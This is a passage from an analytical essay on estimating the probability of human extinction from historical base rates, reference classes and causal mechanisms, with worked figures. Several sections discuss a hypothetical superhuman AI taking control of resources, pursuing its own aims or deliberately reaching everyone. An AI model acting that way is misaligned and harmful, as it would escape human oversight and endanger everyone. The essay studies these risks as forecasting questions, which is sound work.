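A forecaster who had counted Toba as a near extinction would estimate the rate of such crashes from one case in 200,000 years, or about 1 in 200,000 a year. Humans survived that case, so the 1/(*n* + 2) rule, with *n* = 1, gives a 1/3 chance that the next crash would kill everyone. Multiplying the two gives an extinction rate of 1 in 600,000 a year from such crashes. If the forecaster adds 1 in a million a year for all other natural dangers, the total is about 1 in 375,000 a year, or 0.027% a century.

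After reading the evidence from the lakes and the South African coast, the forecaster might give only a 5% chance that Toba was a near extinction. That reduces the 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12 million. The total falls by more than half, to about 1 in 920,000 a year, or 0.011% a century, though the starting figures are rough. Both totals are well below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' ceiling of 1 in 87,000, so counting Toba as a near extinction would not have justified a confident claim of extinction.

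The forecaster also can't use Toba as proof that humans can recover from a few thousand survivors. The people who left Africa are better evidence. Their effective population size fell to less than a tenth of its earlier peak, and their descendants now number in the billions.

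## What the fall of civilisations and past mass deaths show

Historians have dated the beginning and end of several hundred states. Some people argue from these dates that our civilisation will fall because every past one has, while others argue that humans will survive the next fall because they have survived all the earlier ones. Historians also have rough death tolls for the worst wars, famines and epidemics, which a forecaster can try to extrapolate to an event that kills everyone.

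### How long states last

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE. They lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, and their lifespans followed an exponential curve, with many short and a few very long. A constant risk produces that curve, so an empire's age did not affect its chance of ending, much as with Van Valen's species.

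Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same curve for 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. If the risk is constant, an empire has a 0.34% chance of ending each year, or about 29% a century.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then stayed level. They suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage and increasing complexity may gradually weaken states. In the BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), members of the team write that they found the pattern in two databases, of 324 and 291 states. It remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived.

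Ciliberti's result doesn't rule out ageing. He tested the curve on the same data he used to calculate the average lifespan, which makes a good match easier to get, and he notes that a match doesn't prove the risk was constant. Scheffer and colleagues have the larger sample, but it may make young states look safer than they were, because a state that fell after five years often left little for historians to find, and many early failures could be missing.

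### What counts as an end

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, compiled one of the two databases. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a later version with more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them.

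The database has no numerical test for when a state ends. Kemp uses the dates that most experts accept, and they mark very different events. A state may end because its government, economy and society all collapsed, because a warlord replaced the ruling family, or because its form of government changed, as when Rome went from republic to empire. Kemp wants to separate collapses from changes of ruler in future versions, but nobody can use the current version to count collapses. It also contains no death tolls.

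Experts also disagree about how long a single state lasted. If the Byzantine Empire began in 395, when the Roman Empire split for good, it lasted 1,058 years if it ended when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans in 1453, 809 years if it ended when crusaders sacked the city in 1204, or roughly 250 years if it ended in the 7th century, when it lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates. In China, historians usually count each dynasty as a separate state, and Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that none lasted much more than 300 years. If China were counted as one state from 221 BCE to 1912, it would have lasted more than 2,000 years.

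These choices greatly change the average. Open Forum's *Goliath's curse*, a review of Kemp's 2025 book on societal collapse, gives his average for all states. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* measures how long empires lasted at half their greatest size, which gives much shorter lifespans.

| Cases | How the lifespan is measured | Typical lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All states in Kemp's book | Accepted start and end dates | 326 years |
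| 168 empires, from Ciliberti | Rome and Byzantium as one empire, each Chinese dynasty separately | 298 years |
| Arbesman's 41 empires | Start and end dates, up to 600 CE | 220 years |
| States in a database of historical crises, from BBC | Start and end dates | 201 years |
| The largest empires | Duration at half their greatest size | 180 years |
| The largest empires and other major states | Duration at half their greatest size | 100 years |

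Several of the best-known collapses are not in Kemp's database. He left out 30 societies, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui, because experts dispute their dates or it was unclear whether they were states.

### What each conclusion leaves out

The argument that every civilisation falls relies on lists of states that have already fallen. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) points out that researchers study pre-modern states because they can't measure how long a state lasted until it has ended. Even so, the record is good evidence that any particular government is likely to end within a few centuries, though not that its people will die. People went on farming in Italy after the western Roman Empire ended in the 5th century.

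The fact that no fall has ended the species is weak evidence that humanity would survive a worldwide collapse, because each fall reached only a small part of the world. Mycenaean Greece lost its government, its writing and much of its population around 1200 BCE, but this did not affect people in Australia or the Americas. If a forecaster treated Kemp's 440 states as 440 trials, the 1/(*n* + 2) rule would give the next fall a 0.23% chance of killing everyone. But regional falls would have left most of humanity alive whether or not people can survive a worldwide one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

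In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer reports that Kemp calls today's connected world economy a single "Global Goliath". It is the only example of its kind, and it hasn't ended yet. When a state fell in the past, survivors could often move to a neighbouring one, trade with it or relearn lost skills from it. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbour. That is a good reason to expect a slower recovery, but it doesn't explain what would kill people who already live without the world economy.

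People often rebuild after crises. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, when population and maize farming declined and violence increased. They recovered and grew again in between, and their descendants still live in the region.

Kemp goes further and argues that ordinary people were often better off after a state fell. His evidence includes skeletons showing that people around the Mediterranean grew taller after Rome's decline. Skeletons of adult survivors and people born later are weak evidence for this, because when many people die, the rest have more land and food. Europeans became more equal for similar reasons after the Black Death, which killed up to half of them. Written sources can't settle the question either. Peace Magazine's review *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that Kemp himself admits 99.99% of people are missing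 from the historical record.

### Rapa Nui

The geographer Jared Diamond made Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, the most famous example of a society that destroyed itself. In his account, a population of about 15,000 cut down the island's forest, ran short of food and turned to war and cannibalism in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, so his account implies that 80–90% of the islanders died.

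Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested this in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), using DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a French museum. Most or all of them were born after the supposed collapse but before the disasters of the 1860s. If their recent ancestors had gone through a crash that severe, their DNA should show it.

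The team simulated many possible histories of the island. Each had a population bottleneck when Polynesians settled the island around 1250, and some had a second, later bottleneck in which 50% or 90% of the population died. The team estimated population sizes from the simulated DNA, compared them with estimates from the real DNA, and rejected a severe bottleneck in the 1600s. Binghamton University reports that the anthropologists Robert DiNapoli and Carl Lipo had reached the same conclusion by modelling radiocarbon dates and environmental records.

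Part of the older account is still true. Diamond replied to Open Forum's reviewer that the island lost all its forest and almost all its native tree species, and the DNA study doesn't contradict the claim that people changed the environment. Lipo gives rats a major role in the loss of the trees, according to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island’s deforestation, study reveals*. But the loss of the forest doesn't establish that the island lost 80–90% of its people.

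Outsiders did cause a catastrophe on the island in the 1860s. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110, which is 93% below even the lowest estimate from the 1700s. The Rapanui survived as a people, but ships continued to visit, so their recovery doesn't show whether an isolated population could have recovered.

For decades, writers used Rapa Nui as a small model of how humanity might exhaust the Earth. A forecaster who had relied heavily on it would now have to reclassify it from an example of environmental collapse to an example of what slavery and a new disease can do. Other famous cases rest on similarly thin evidence, so a conclusion that depends on two or three of them is fragile.

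### The Americas after 1492

The worst known loss of life in any large population followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that about 90% of them had died by 1600. Nobody took a census before the epidemics, and other estimates of the original population range from under 10 million to over 100 million, so the percentage who died is also uncertain.

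The collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived resembles extinction more closely than the fall of Rome does. People died mainly of diseases that were new to them, brought by newcomers who had better weapons. War, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics deadlier. The deaths spread across two continents and continued for generations, and some smaller peoples disappeared completely.

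Even so, about 6 million people were left, and tens of millions of their descendants are alive today. People who survived a disease such as smallpox were immune to it, and epidemics spread less easily among scattered groups. Many colonists also wanted the survivors as workers. An enemy who wanted everyone dead, or a disease that left no one immune, would have been more dangerous. But reducing 6 million people to one would have taken nearly seven more successive declines of 90%.

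### Extending the record of mass deaths

The base rates given earlier were about 2% a year for events that kill at least 1% of humanity within a decade and about 0.2% for those that kill at least 10%. They come from a count of wars, famines and epidemics since 1500, many of which had several causes. For example, famine often weakened people before an epidemic.

The count is uncertain. The depopulation of the Americas may have killed a tenth of humanity, but it took about a century, so only its separate epidemics can count under a ten-year limit. Recorded catastrophes of all sizes become much more common between 1850 and 1950, probably because of better records as well as more disasters. A rate of 0.2% a year means only one event in five centuries, so one more or one fewer would change the rate greatly.

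To get from 10% to 100%, a forecaster has to assume a curve. Adult heights have a thin tail, which means that extreme cases are so rare that nobody is twice as tall as average. Deaths in wars and epidemics have a heavy tail, in which a few events are many times worse than a typical one. Researchers often describe such a tail with a power law. If the yearly rate of events that kill at least 10% of humanity is 0.2%, the rate of events that kill at least a share *s* is

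0.2% × (*s* / 10%)^(−α).

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare if α is 1, and a hundred times as rare if α is 2.

The economist Robin Hanson applied power laws to human extinction in 2008 and cited an exponent of about 0.41 for deaths in wars. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues analysed epidemics since 1600 and found an exponent of about 0.71. These figures come from slightly different measures, since Marani's team counted the share of humanity that an epidemic killed per year. The count of events since 1500 fits an exponent of about 1. Putting each into the formula with *s* = 100% gives:

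| Exponent α | Yearly chance of an event that kills everyone | Chance in a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.41 (wars) | 1 in 1,300 | 7.5% |
| 0.71 (epidemics) | 1 in 2,600 | 3.8% |
| 1 (all events since 1500) | 1 in 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 2 (for comparison) | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% |

The answer changes almost 40-fold with the exponent, although all four curves start from the same rate at 10%. The record has too few large events to show which curve is right. Even for smaller events, it doesn't match the curve with an exponent of 1, which gives one event that kills at least 0.1% of humanity about every five years. The record has one about every 12 years, perhaps because historians missed some.

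These figures are all far below the 2.3% a year that a confident claim of extinction this century requires. Past events that killed at least 1% of humanity have occurred at a slightly lower rate than that.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with human survival. At a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, humans would have faced an average of 40 extinction-level events in 200,000 years, with about a 1 in 200 quadrillion chance of avoiding them all. A defender of the curve could reply that large wars, famines and epidemics need farming and dense populations. Over the 5,000 years since the first states, the same rate gives a 37% chance of survival, so surviving that period is only weak evidence against the rate.

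A more basic problem is that the curve does not account for who is left. With an exponent of 1, events that kill at least 90% of humanity happen at a rate of 0.022% a year, and events that kill everyone at 0.02%. Nine out of ten catastrophes that killed at least 90% of people would therefore kill everyone. That seems far too many, because the last 800 million people would include those hardest to reach, best supplied or naturally immune.

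One could count survivors instead. Starting from 800 million people, it takes six more losses of 90% to leave 800, which might be too few for the group to last. If each loss has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all six is 1 in 64, and the risk falls from 2% a century to about 0.035%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 1.2%. No one has data for these chances, since no recorded event has come near the first of the six losses worldwide. The chances depend on what is killing people and whether it becomes weaker or stronger as fewer people remain.

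Hanson also recognised that extinction depends on whether the last few people survive, and he proposed stocked refuges for them. A refuge that saved a few hundred people would barely change the death toll, but it could prevent extinction.

### From collapse to extinction

Diamond told Open Forum's reviewer that he put the chance of a global collapse within the next century "somewhere between 49% and 51%". If he is right, the chance of extinction through such a collapse would be about 50% even if every collapse ended in extinction. A confident claim of extinction that relies on collapse therefore requires both that collapse is nearly certain and that it would almost certainly lead to extinction.

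The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined the second step in 2020. She judged it extremely unlikely that humanity would die out within about a generation of a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, even if it also destroyed much infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. When she raised the death toll to 99.99%, leaving about 800,000 people, she still thought extinction fairly unlikely. These are judgements rather than measurements, but others can check what they rest on, such as how much food would be left for each survivor and how many separate groups there would be.

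Having many groups of survivors makes extinction much less likely if the groups' fates are independent. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 1,000 groups, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is then 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a single cause threatens all the groups, such as years of darkness after a nuclear war, their fates are not independent, and the chance could be as high as 99%. Someone who predicts extinction after a collapse therefore has to identify a danger that reaches every group and lasts longer than their supplies.

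People could survive for centuries without rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Haydn Belfield, another researcher on catastrophic risk, treated survival and recovery as separate questions in a 2023 chapter on collapse. Survivors would have fewer easily mined fuels and ores than people had before the Industrial Revolution, but they would also have scrap metal, books and crops that farmers have already bred. A failure to rebuild might be an existential catastrophe, and it would leave people exposed to natural dangers for longer. At Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, 1,000 extra years of exposure would add about a 1.1% chance of extinction, though a small population would face a higher risk.

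## Choosing a reference class when the cause is new

A forecaster can take a base rate from our own survival record, from other species or from past collapses, and these rates can differ by a factor of thousands. When someone claims that a new technology will kill everyone, the forecaster has to decide which of these rates applies, if any.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866 with the example of an insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live to 61. Most Englishmen of 50 would reach that age, but most people with tuberculosis at the time would not. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own rate. The rates don't show which class to use, and philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

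In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer can often do that for a 50-year-old man who has had tuberculosis, because there are many such men. But each added detail leaves fewer cases, and for an event that has never happened, the narrowest class has none.

Stating a degree of belief without choosing a reference class doesn't help much. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat probability as personal belief. Some versions of these accounts escape it, but he thinks they give people no guidance about what to believe.

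Insurers have an advantage over extinction forecasters because they make many predictions at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for a single one. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They conclude that past cases can't supply a reliable probability of extinction from AI, because no suitable reference class exists.

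### Five classes for one question

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected base rates to estimate how likely a superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction. The table gives his figures for the first 50 years after someone builds one.

| Reference class | What he counted | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | Large animals lost after humans arrived, birds lost to introduced mammals, and similar cases | 6.7% | 0.52% |
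| Other alleged causes of human extinction | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Inventions so far, none of which caused extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded accidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defective products | Faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
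| All five, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The largest figures dominate an ordinary average. Very small figures have much more influence on the geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculated by converting each probability to odds and averaging the logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure. The ordinary average kept the zeros, which is why it is lower than the geometric mean for AI systems.

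He also looked at how much wealth and activity governments and companies control, as examples of past transfers of power from individuals. His estimates ranged from about 5% to 50%. They don't measure the risk of extinction, because people usually survive such transfers. He concluded that AI is much more likely to gain control of resources than to kill everyone.

Freitas-Groff describes his weights only in words: the most for newcomer species, then other alleged causes, and far less for the rest. Weights of about 54%, 38% and 8% reproduce both of his totals. In base-10 logarithms of the odds, the geometric mean is

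0.54 × (−2.28) + 0.38 × (−5.44) + 0.08 × (−2.53) = −3.50,

and 10^(−3.50) is about 0.032%. With these approximate weights, anyone can see what happens when a class is left out.

| Classes included | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 3.75% | 0.032% |
| Without newcomer species | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| Without other alleged causes | 6% | 0.5% |

Two forecasters who agree on everything except which one of the five classes to drop could get geometric means about 400 times apart. The choice of average also changes the combined estimate for all five classes by a factor of more than 100.

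### Reference class tennis

The choice of cases within a class can matter just as much. In Freitas-Groff's data, half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. But he points out that humans are one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The rate falls to about 6% if the class is "species that met a new great ape", and to 0.1% if it is "species that met a new primate", for which he divides by 450.

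The fossils of our own relatives can also support very different base rates. Someone could argue that more capable hominins repeatedly replaced less capable ones, which would put the rate near 100%, but some of the older species probably evolved into the newer ones, and others interbred with them. If only the Neanderthals died out because of *Homo sapiens*, out of about 18 species in our genus, the rate is about 6%, and even the cause of their extinction is disputed.

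People on both sides of the argument about AI choose reference classes that suit their case. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but adds that this is only mild comfort. kpurens, a pseudonymous commenter on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, instead uses the class of upright, social species, saying that humans are the last of a dozen or so and displaced the others. Forecasters call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

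Yudkowsky has complained for two decades about how people use reference classes. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he objects to people who announce an "outside view" as if it ended the argument. He thinks that in cases like AI, people look for a reference class that supports what they already believe.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Robin Hanson, who applied power laws to extinction, suggested a way to find a reference class for any unprecedented event. He would collect all the predictions of events that someone called unlike anything before and count how many came true. Yudkowsky replied in the same exchange that if a class isn't immediately obvious, "you can't make one up" and call the result an outside view.

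Hanson's class would be a useful check on people who exaggerate how new something is, but it would be hard to compile fairly, because people forget most failed predictions and successful ones soon stop looking strange. For extinction, it has the same defect as the list of failed doomsdays, since nobody would be left to add a success.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a broader criticism in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. He found that people used "outside view" to mean extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. People then give the other methods authority because forecasting from past cases has a good record, even though those methods have no such record.

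Kokotajlo would keep reference classes but call the weaker comparisons "analogies". A reference class should have many members that closely resemble the new case. As a rough test, the new case should differ from the members no more than they differ from one another. A student's next essay easily passes this test when compared with the student's past assignments. The psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues found that students who expected to finish their assignments ten days early finished about one day early, which is when they said they usually finished. A superhuman AI differs too much from the members of every class in the table to pass the test.

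### What a poor class is still good for

Freitas-Groff answers some of this well, arguing that some classes are more plausible than others even when none is ideal, and that the spread of rates shows which estimates are reasonable. People are also bad at judging very small probabilities without something to compare them with, so a class that is wrong by a factor of ten may still be better than an intuition that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

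Listing the classes also shows what a forecaster must rely on to reach a given number. Freitas-Groff thinks only one of the classes he examined, large animals after humans arrived, could suggest a high probability of extinction. The highest figure in that class is 67%, the share of genera (groups of related species) that died out. Estimates below about 20% fit several of his classes. So someone who cites base rates for a 95% chance of extinction has either chosen one extreme class and exceeded its highest figure, or is relying on a different kind of argument.

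Averaging several reference classes is useful discipline, but only if the classes have some connection with the new cause. An irrelevant class adds no information, however carefully the forecaster weights it. Including lottery wins, for example, would lower the geometric mean without providing any evidence about AI.

### Classes that share a cause

Toxicologists face a similar choice when they decide which animals to use as a guide to humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses one example in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce in stored food, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more cancer, but that alone didn't prove that aflatoxins were the cause, and testing them on people would have been unethical.

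Researchers therefore compared how the three species break down the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but at the second stage mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. Rats were the better guide to humans, even though rats and mice resemble each other far more than either resembles humans.

Similarity in general is a weaker guide. *Extrapolation of carcinogenicity between species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species does so in a second about 75% of the time. But about half of the chemicals tested cause cancer, so the result in the first species raises the probability only from 50% to 75%, which takes a likelihood ratio of just 3.

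Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers seem to need to know what the poison does in humans before they can tell whether rats are a good guide, but then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel proposes comparing only the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. Trott explains that a similarity late in the process can also be evidence that the hidden earlier stages are alike.

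Extinction forecasters can use the same method, but while the researchers could study human cells in a laboratory, nobody can observe the later stages of an extinction that hasn't happened. Forecasters can still compare the early stages and ask why the members of a reference class turned out as they did.

According to Freitas-Groff, humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Humans evolved in the Old World and arrived suddenly in the other places, so a likely reason is that animals there had no time to adapt to hunters. If that is right, the useful reference class for AI depends on whether AI would also arrive suddenly. The forecaster has to judge that from the details of AI, not from counts of extinct animals.

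Freitas-Groff considered the objection that hunting and disease killed these animals and might have no counterpart in AI. He replied that the cases all involved a newcomer using an environment without regard for its neighbours. That gives the cases a shared cause, but the two sides disagree about whether a superhuman AI would behave that way, so the reference class will persuade only people who already think it might.

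His 50-year figures include a second assumption of this kind, so the base rate already contains a guess about how AI would work. Humans took tens of thousands of years to cause these extinctions. To convert them into a risk over 50 years, Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the possibility that AI would act at the speed of its computing, and so do as much in 50 years as humans did in all that time. He gave the other half to the possibility that AI would act no faster than humans did, in which case the 50-year risk is about zero.

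Even choosing a base rate therefore requires some idea of the mechanism, but a rough idea is enough. For example, we can ask whether newcomers with better weapons usually destroy their rivals even if we don't know which weapon a hostile newcomer would use.

A reference class may also share only one part of the new cause's mechanism. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* observes that its worst events either began on a large scale, as some famines did, or had a way to grow. Diseases and invasive species grow by copying themselves, and armies by coordinating. An engineered virus belongs with the diseases, so past epidemics are good evidence about how widely it might spread, but poor evidence about whether it would kill the last isolated groups. Small or remote populations are a better class for that question.

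### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Sometimes the right reference class exists but has hardly any members. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and people often cite this as evidence that deterrence works.

The rule of thumb used earlier, 1/(*n* + 2), comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed that before seeing any evidence, every possible rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is then

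(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With no nuclear wars in 81 years, the chance of one in the coming year is 1/83, or 1.2%. The same assumption gives the chance of no nuclear war in the next *m* years as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For a century this is 82/182, so the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 55%.

These numbers owe a lot to the assumption and not much to the record. Freitas-Groff used a different standard starting point for past inventions, one that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. It replaces 1/(*n* + 2) with 1/(2*n* + 2), which cuts the chance for the coming year to 0.6%. The record itself fits a very wide range of rates:

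| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |

Only the bottom row looks clearly wrong. Eight decades without a nuclear war favor an annual rate of 0.01% over one of 1% by a likelihood ratio of just over 2, although a nuclear war in the next century is very unlikely at the lower rate and more likely than not at the higher one.

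Deciding what to count as a trial also requires some idea of the cause. If the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki count, there has been one nuclear war in 82 years, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. If the danger is an exchange between two nuclear powers, 1945 doesn't count, because only the United States had the bomb. The years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 don't count either, which leaves 77 years without such an exchange and a chance of 1/79, or 1.3%.

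Using past inventions as the reference class has the same problem. With ten kinds of threatening invention and no extinctions, Freitas-Groff's starting point gives a 4.5% chance that the next kind causes one. That record would have less than a 1% chance of occurring only if the rate per kind were above 37%. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, *n* is zero and Laplace's rule gives 1/2, whatever the question. The rule would give a new machine an even chance of killing everyone and an even chance of ending all disease.

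### A procedure for choosing

A forecaster can't remove judgement from the choice of class, but can make it harder to choose a class for its answer.

1. List the possible classes before looking up any rates, and ask someone who disagrees to add to the list.
2. For each class, write down why its members turned out as they did.
3. Drop any class whose cause the new case doesn't share. If it shares only one part of the mechanism, use the class for that part.
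4. Look up the rates of the remaining classes, and report the lowest and highest instead of a single average.

For AI, this rules out most of the reference classes in the table. Cars with bad brakes kill the people in and around them, for reasons that don't explain how eight billion people could die. Freitas-Groff himself found that no standard curve fitted the deaths from AI accidents. Asteroids and exploding stars share little with AI except that people worry about them, though they provide some evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone.

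Earlier inventions remain a possible reference class because people made them and had to learn to control them. Newcomer species also remain one for anyone who thinks an AI might pursue its own aims without regard for people. The rates for inventions range from about 0.6% to 6%, and those for species range from zero to 67%.

Even the top of that range is below the 90% needed for a confident claim. Someone who starts at 67% needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 to reach 90%, and someone who starts at 0.6% needs a ratio of about 1,500. That evidence has to come from the details of the cause itself, because the reference classes can't provide it.

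## Testing a proposed mechanism link by link

A mechanism can provide that evidence, but only if the chain goes all the way to the last survivors. The cause must do five things:

1. It must occur.
2. It must reach every group of people, including those on remote islands, at polar stations and aboard submarines.
3. It must kill the people it reaches or leave them unable to have children.
4. It must outlast their food stores and shelters.
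5. It must defeat whatever they do to save themselves.

Accounts of disaster usually focus on how the cause arises and how many people it kills. In 2018 the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophes by which of 45 critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. But they were studying any disaster that could kill a large share of humanity, so they didn't focus on what happens to the last few people.

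*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it becomes global anyway. The paper also sets out the ways a danger could get past resilience.

| Type of risk | How it ends the species | Example |
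| --- | --- | --- |
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could live | A burst of radiation from space |
| Vector | People carry it with them | A pandemic |
| Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | A hostile group or machine |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Years of darkness after an asteroid impact |
| Capability | Society loses an ability it needs, and a later danger kills the rest | A collapse with no recovery |

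Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside the possibility of a danger reaching everyone by chance, because that would take extraordinarily bad luck. Anyone who proposes a mechanism should therefore be able to say which row it belongs to.

### Why the last fraction matters

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. His team at RAND thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

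How many people a danger reaches can matter more than how deadly it is. Suppose a disease infects all but 1% of humanity and kills 99.99% of those it infects. About 800,000 infected people would survive, along with 83 million who never caught it, and a higher fatality rate would shrink only the first group.

The last survivors would also tend to be the hardest people to reach or kill, so a forecaster can't assume that whatever killed the first 99% would kill the last 1% as easily. But if 800,000 survivors were scattered at random, a city of a million would have only 100 people left, and some of them might never find a group large enough to last.

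### Multiplying the links

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that everyone dies if it becomes global. If c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 1%, then p is 0.2%.

A confident claim is hard to support by a single route because the probabilities of the links multiply. For five links to give a total of 90%, they must average about 98%, and one link at 85% brings the total below 90% even if the other four are certain. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. If that were a claim about extinction by one five-link route, the links would have to average 99.998%.

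But multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look improbable. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each about a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. In 2016 Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

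He identified three mistakes. People estimate the probability of each stage from what they believe today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. For example, a candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won the early votes is stronger than he looked at the start, so he is more likely to pass the next stage. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they forget there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

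Reluctance to assign high probabilities can by itself make the total too low. If someone gives each of five links 90%, the total is 59%. If a critic splits every link in two and gives each half 90%, the total falls to 35%, although nobody has learned anything new. The halves of a 90% link should average about 95%, since their product must still be 90%.

Other routes can raise the total a great deal. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each give

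1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

Seven independent routes to extinction, each with a 30% chance, would give a 92% chance overall, so a confident claim doesn't strictly need any single route to be close to certain. In practice the routes are rarely independent, because most of them would have to kill everyone in the same remote communities.

People who predict doom are prone to the opposite mistake of overestimating the probability of a detailed story. Kahneman and Tversky found that a story can seem more probable when it has more detail, although adding detail can never make it more probable. A forecaster can reduce both errors by using a few broad links, estimating the probability of each one as if the earlier links had happened, and then adding the probability of other routes to extinction.

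### The bomb that might have ignited the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the first atomic bombs, suggested that one might set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's heat could make atomic nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released more energy than the hot air lost, the reaction would spread around the planet.

This mechanism would easily have met the later requirements, since burning air would reach every shelter and leave nobody time to respond. The claim therefore depended on whether the fire could spread, which physicists could calculate. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946. They compared the energy fusion would add at each temperature with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, so the fire would go out.

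"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. This caution was reasonable. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly treated part of its fuel as almost inert.

A forecaster should therefore allow for a mistake in the calculation:

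risk = (chance it is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong).

Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the 1946 calculation contained a fatal error, and a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere if it did. The risk would then have been at least 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated figure was. Since 1946, countries have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, including one of about 50 megatons, and none has ignited the atmosphere.

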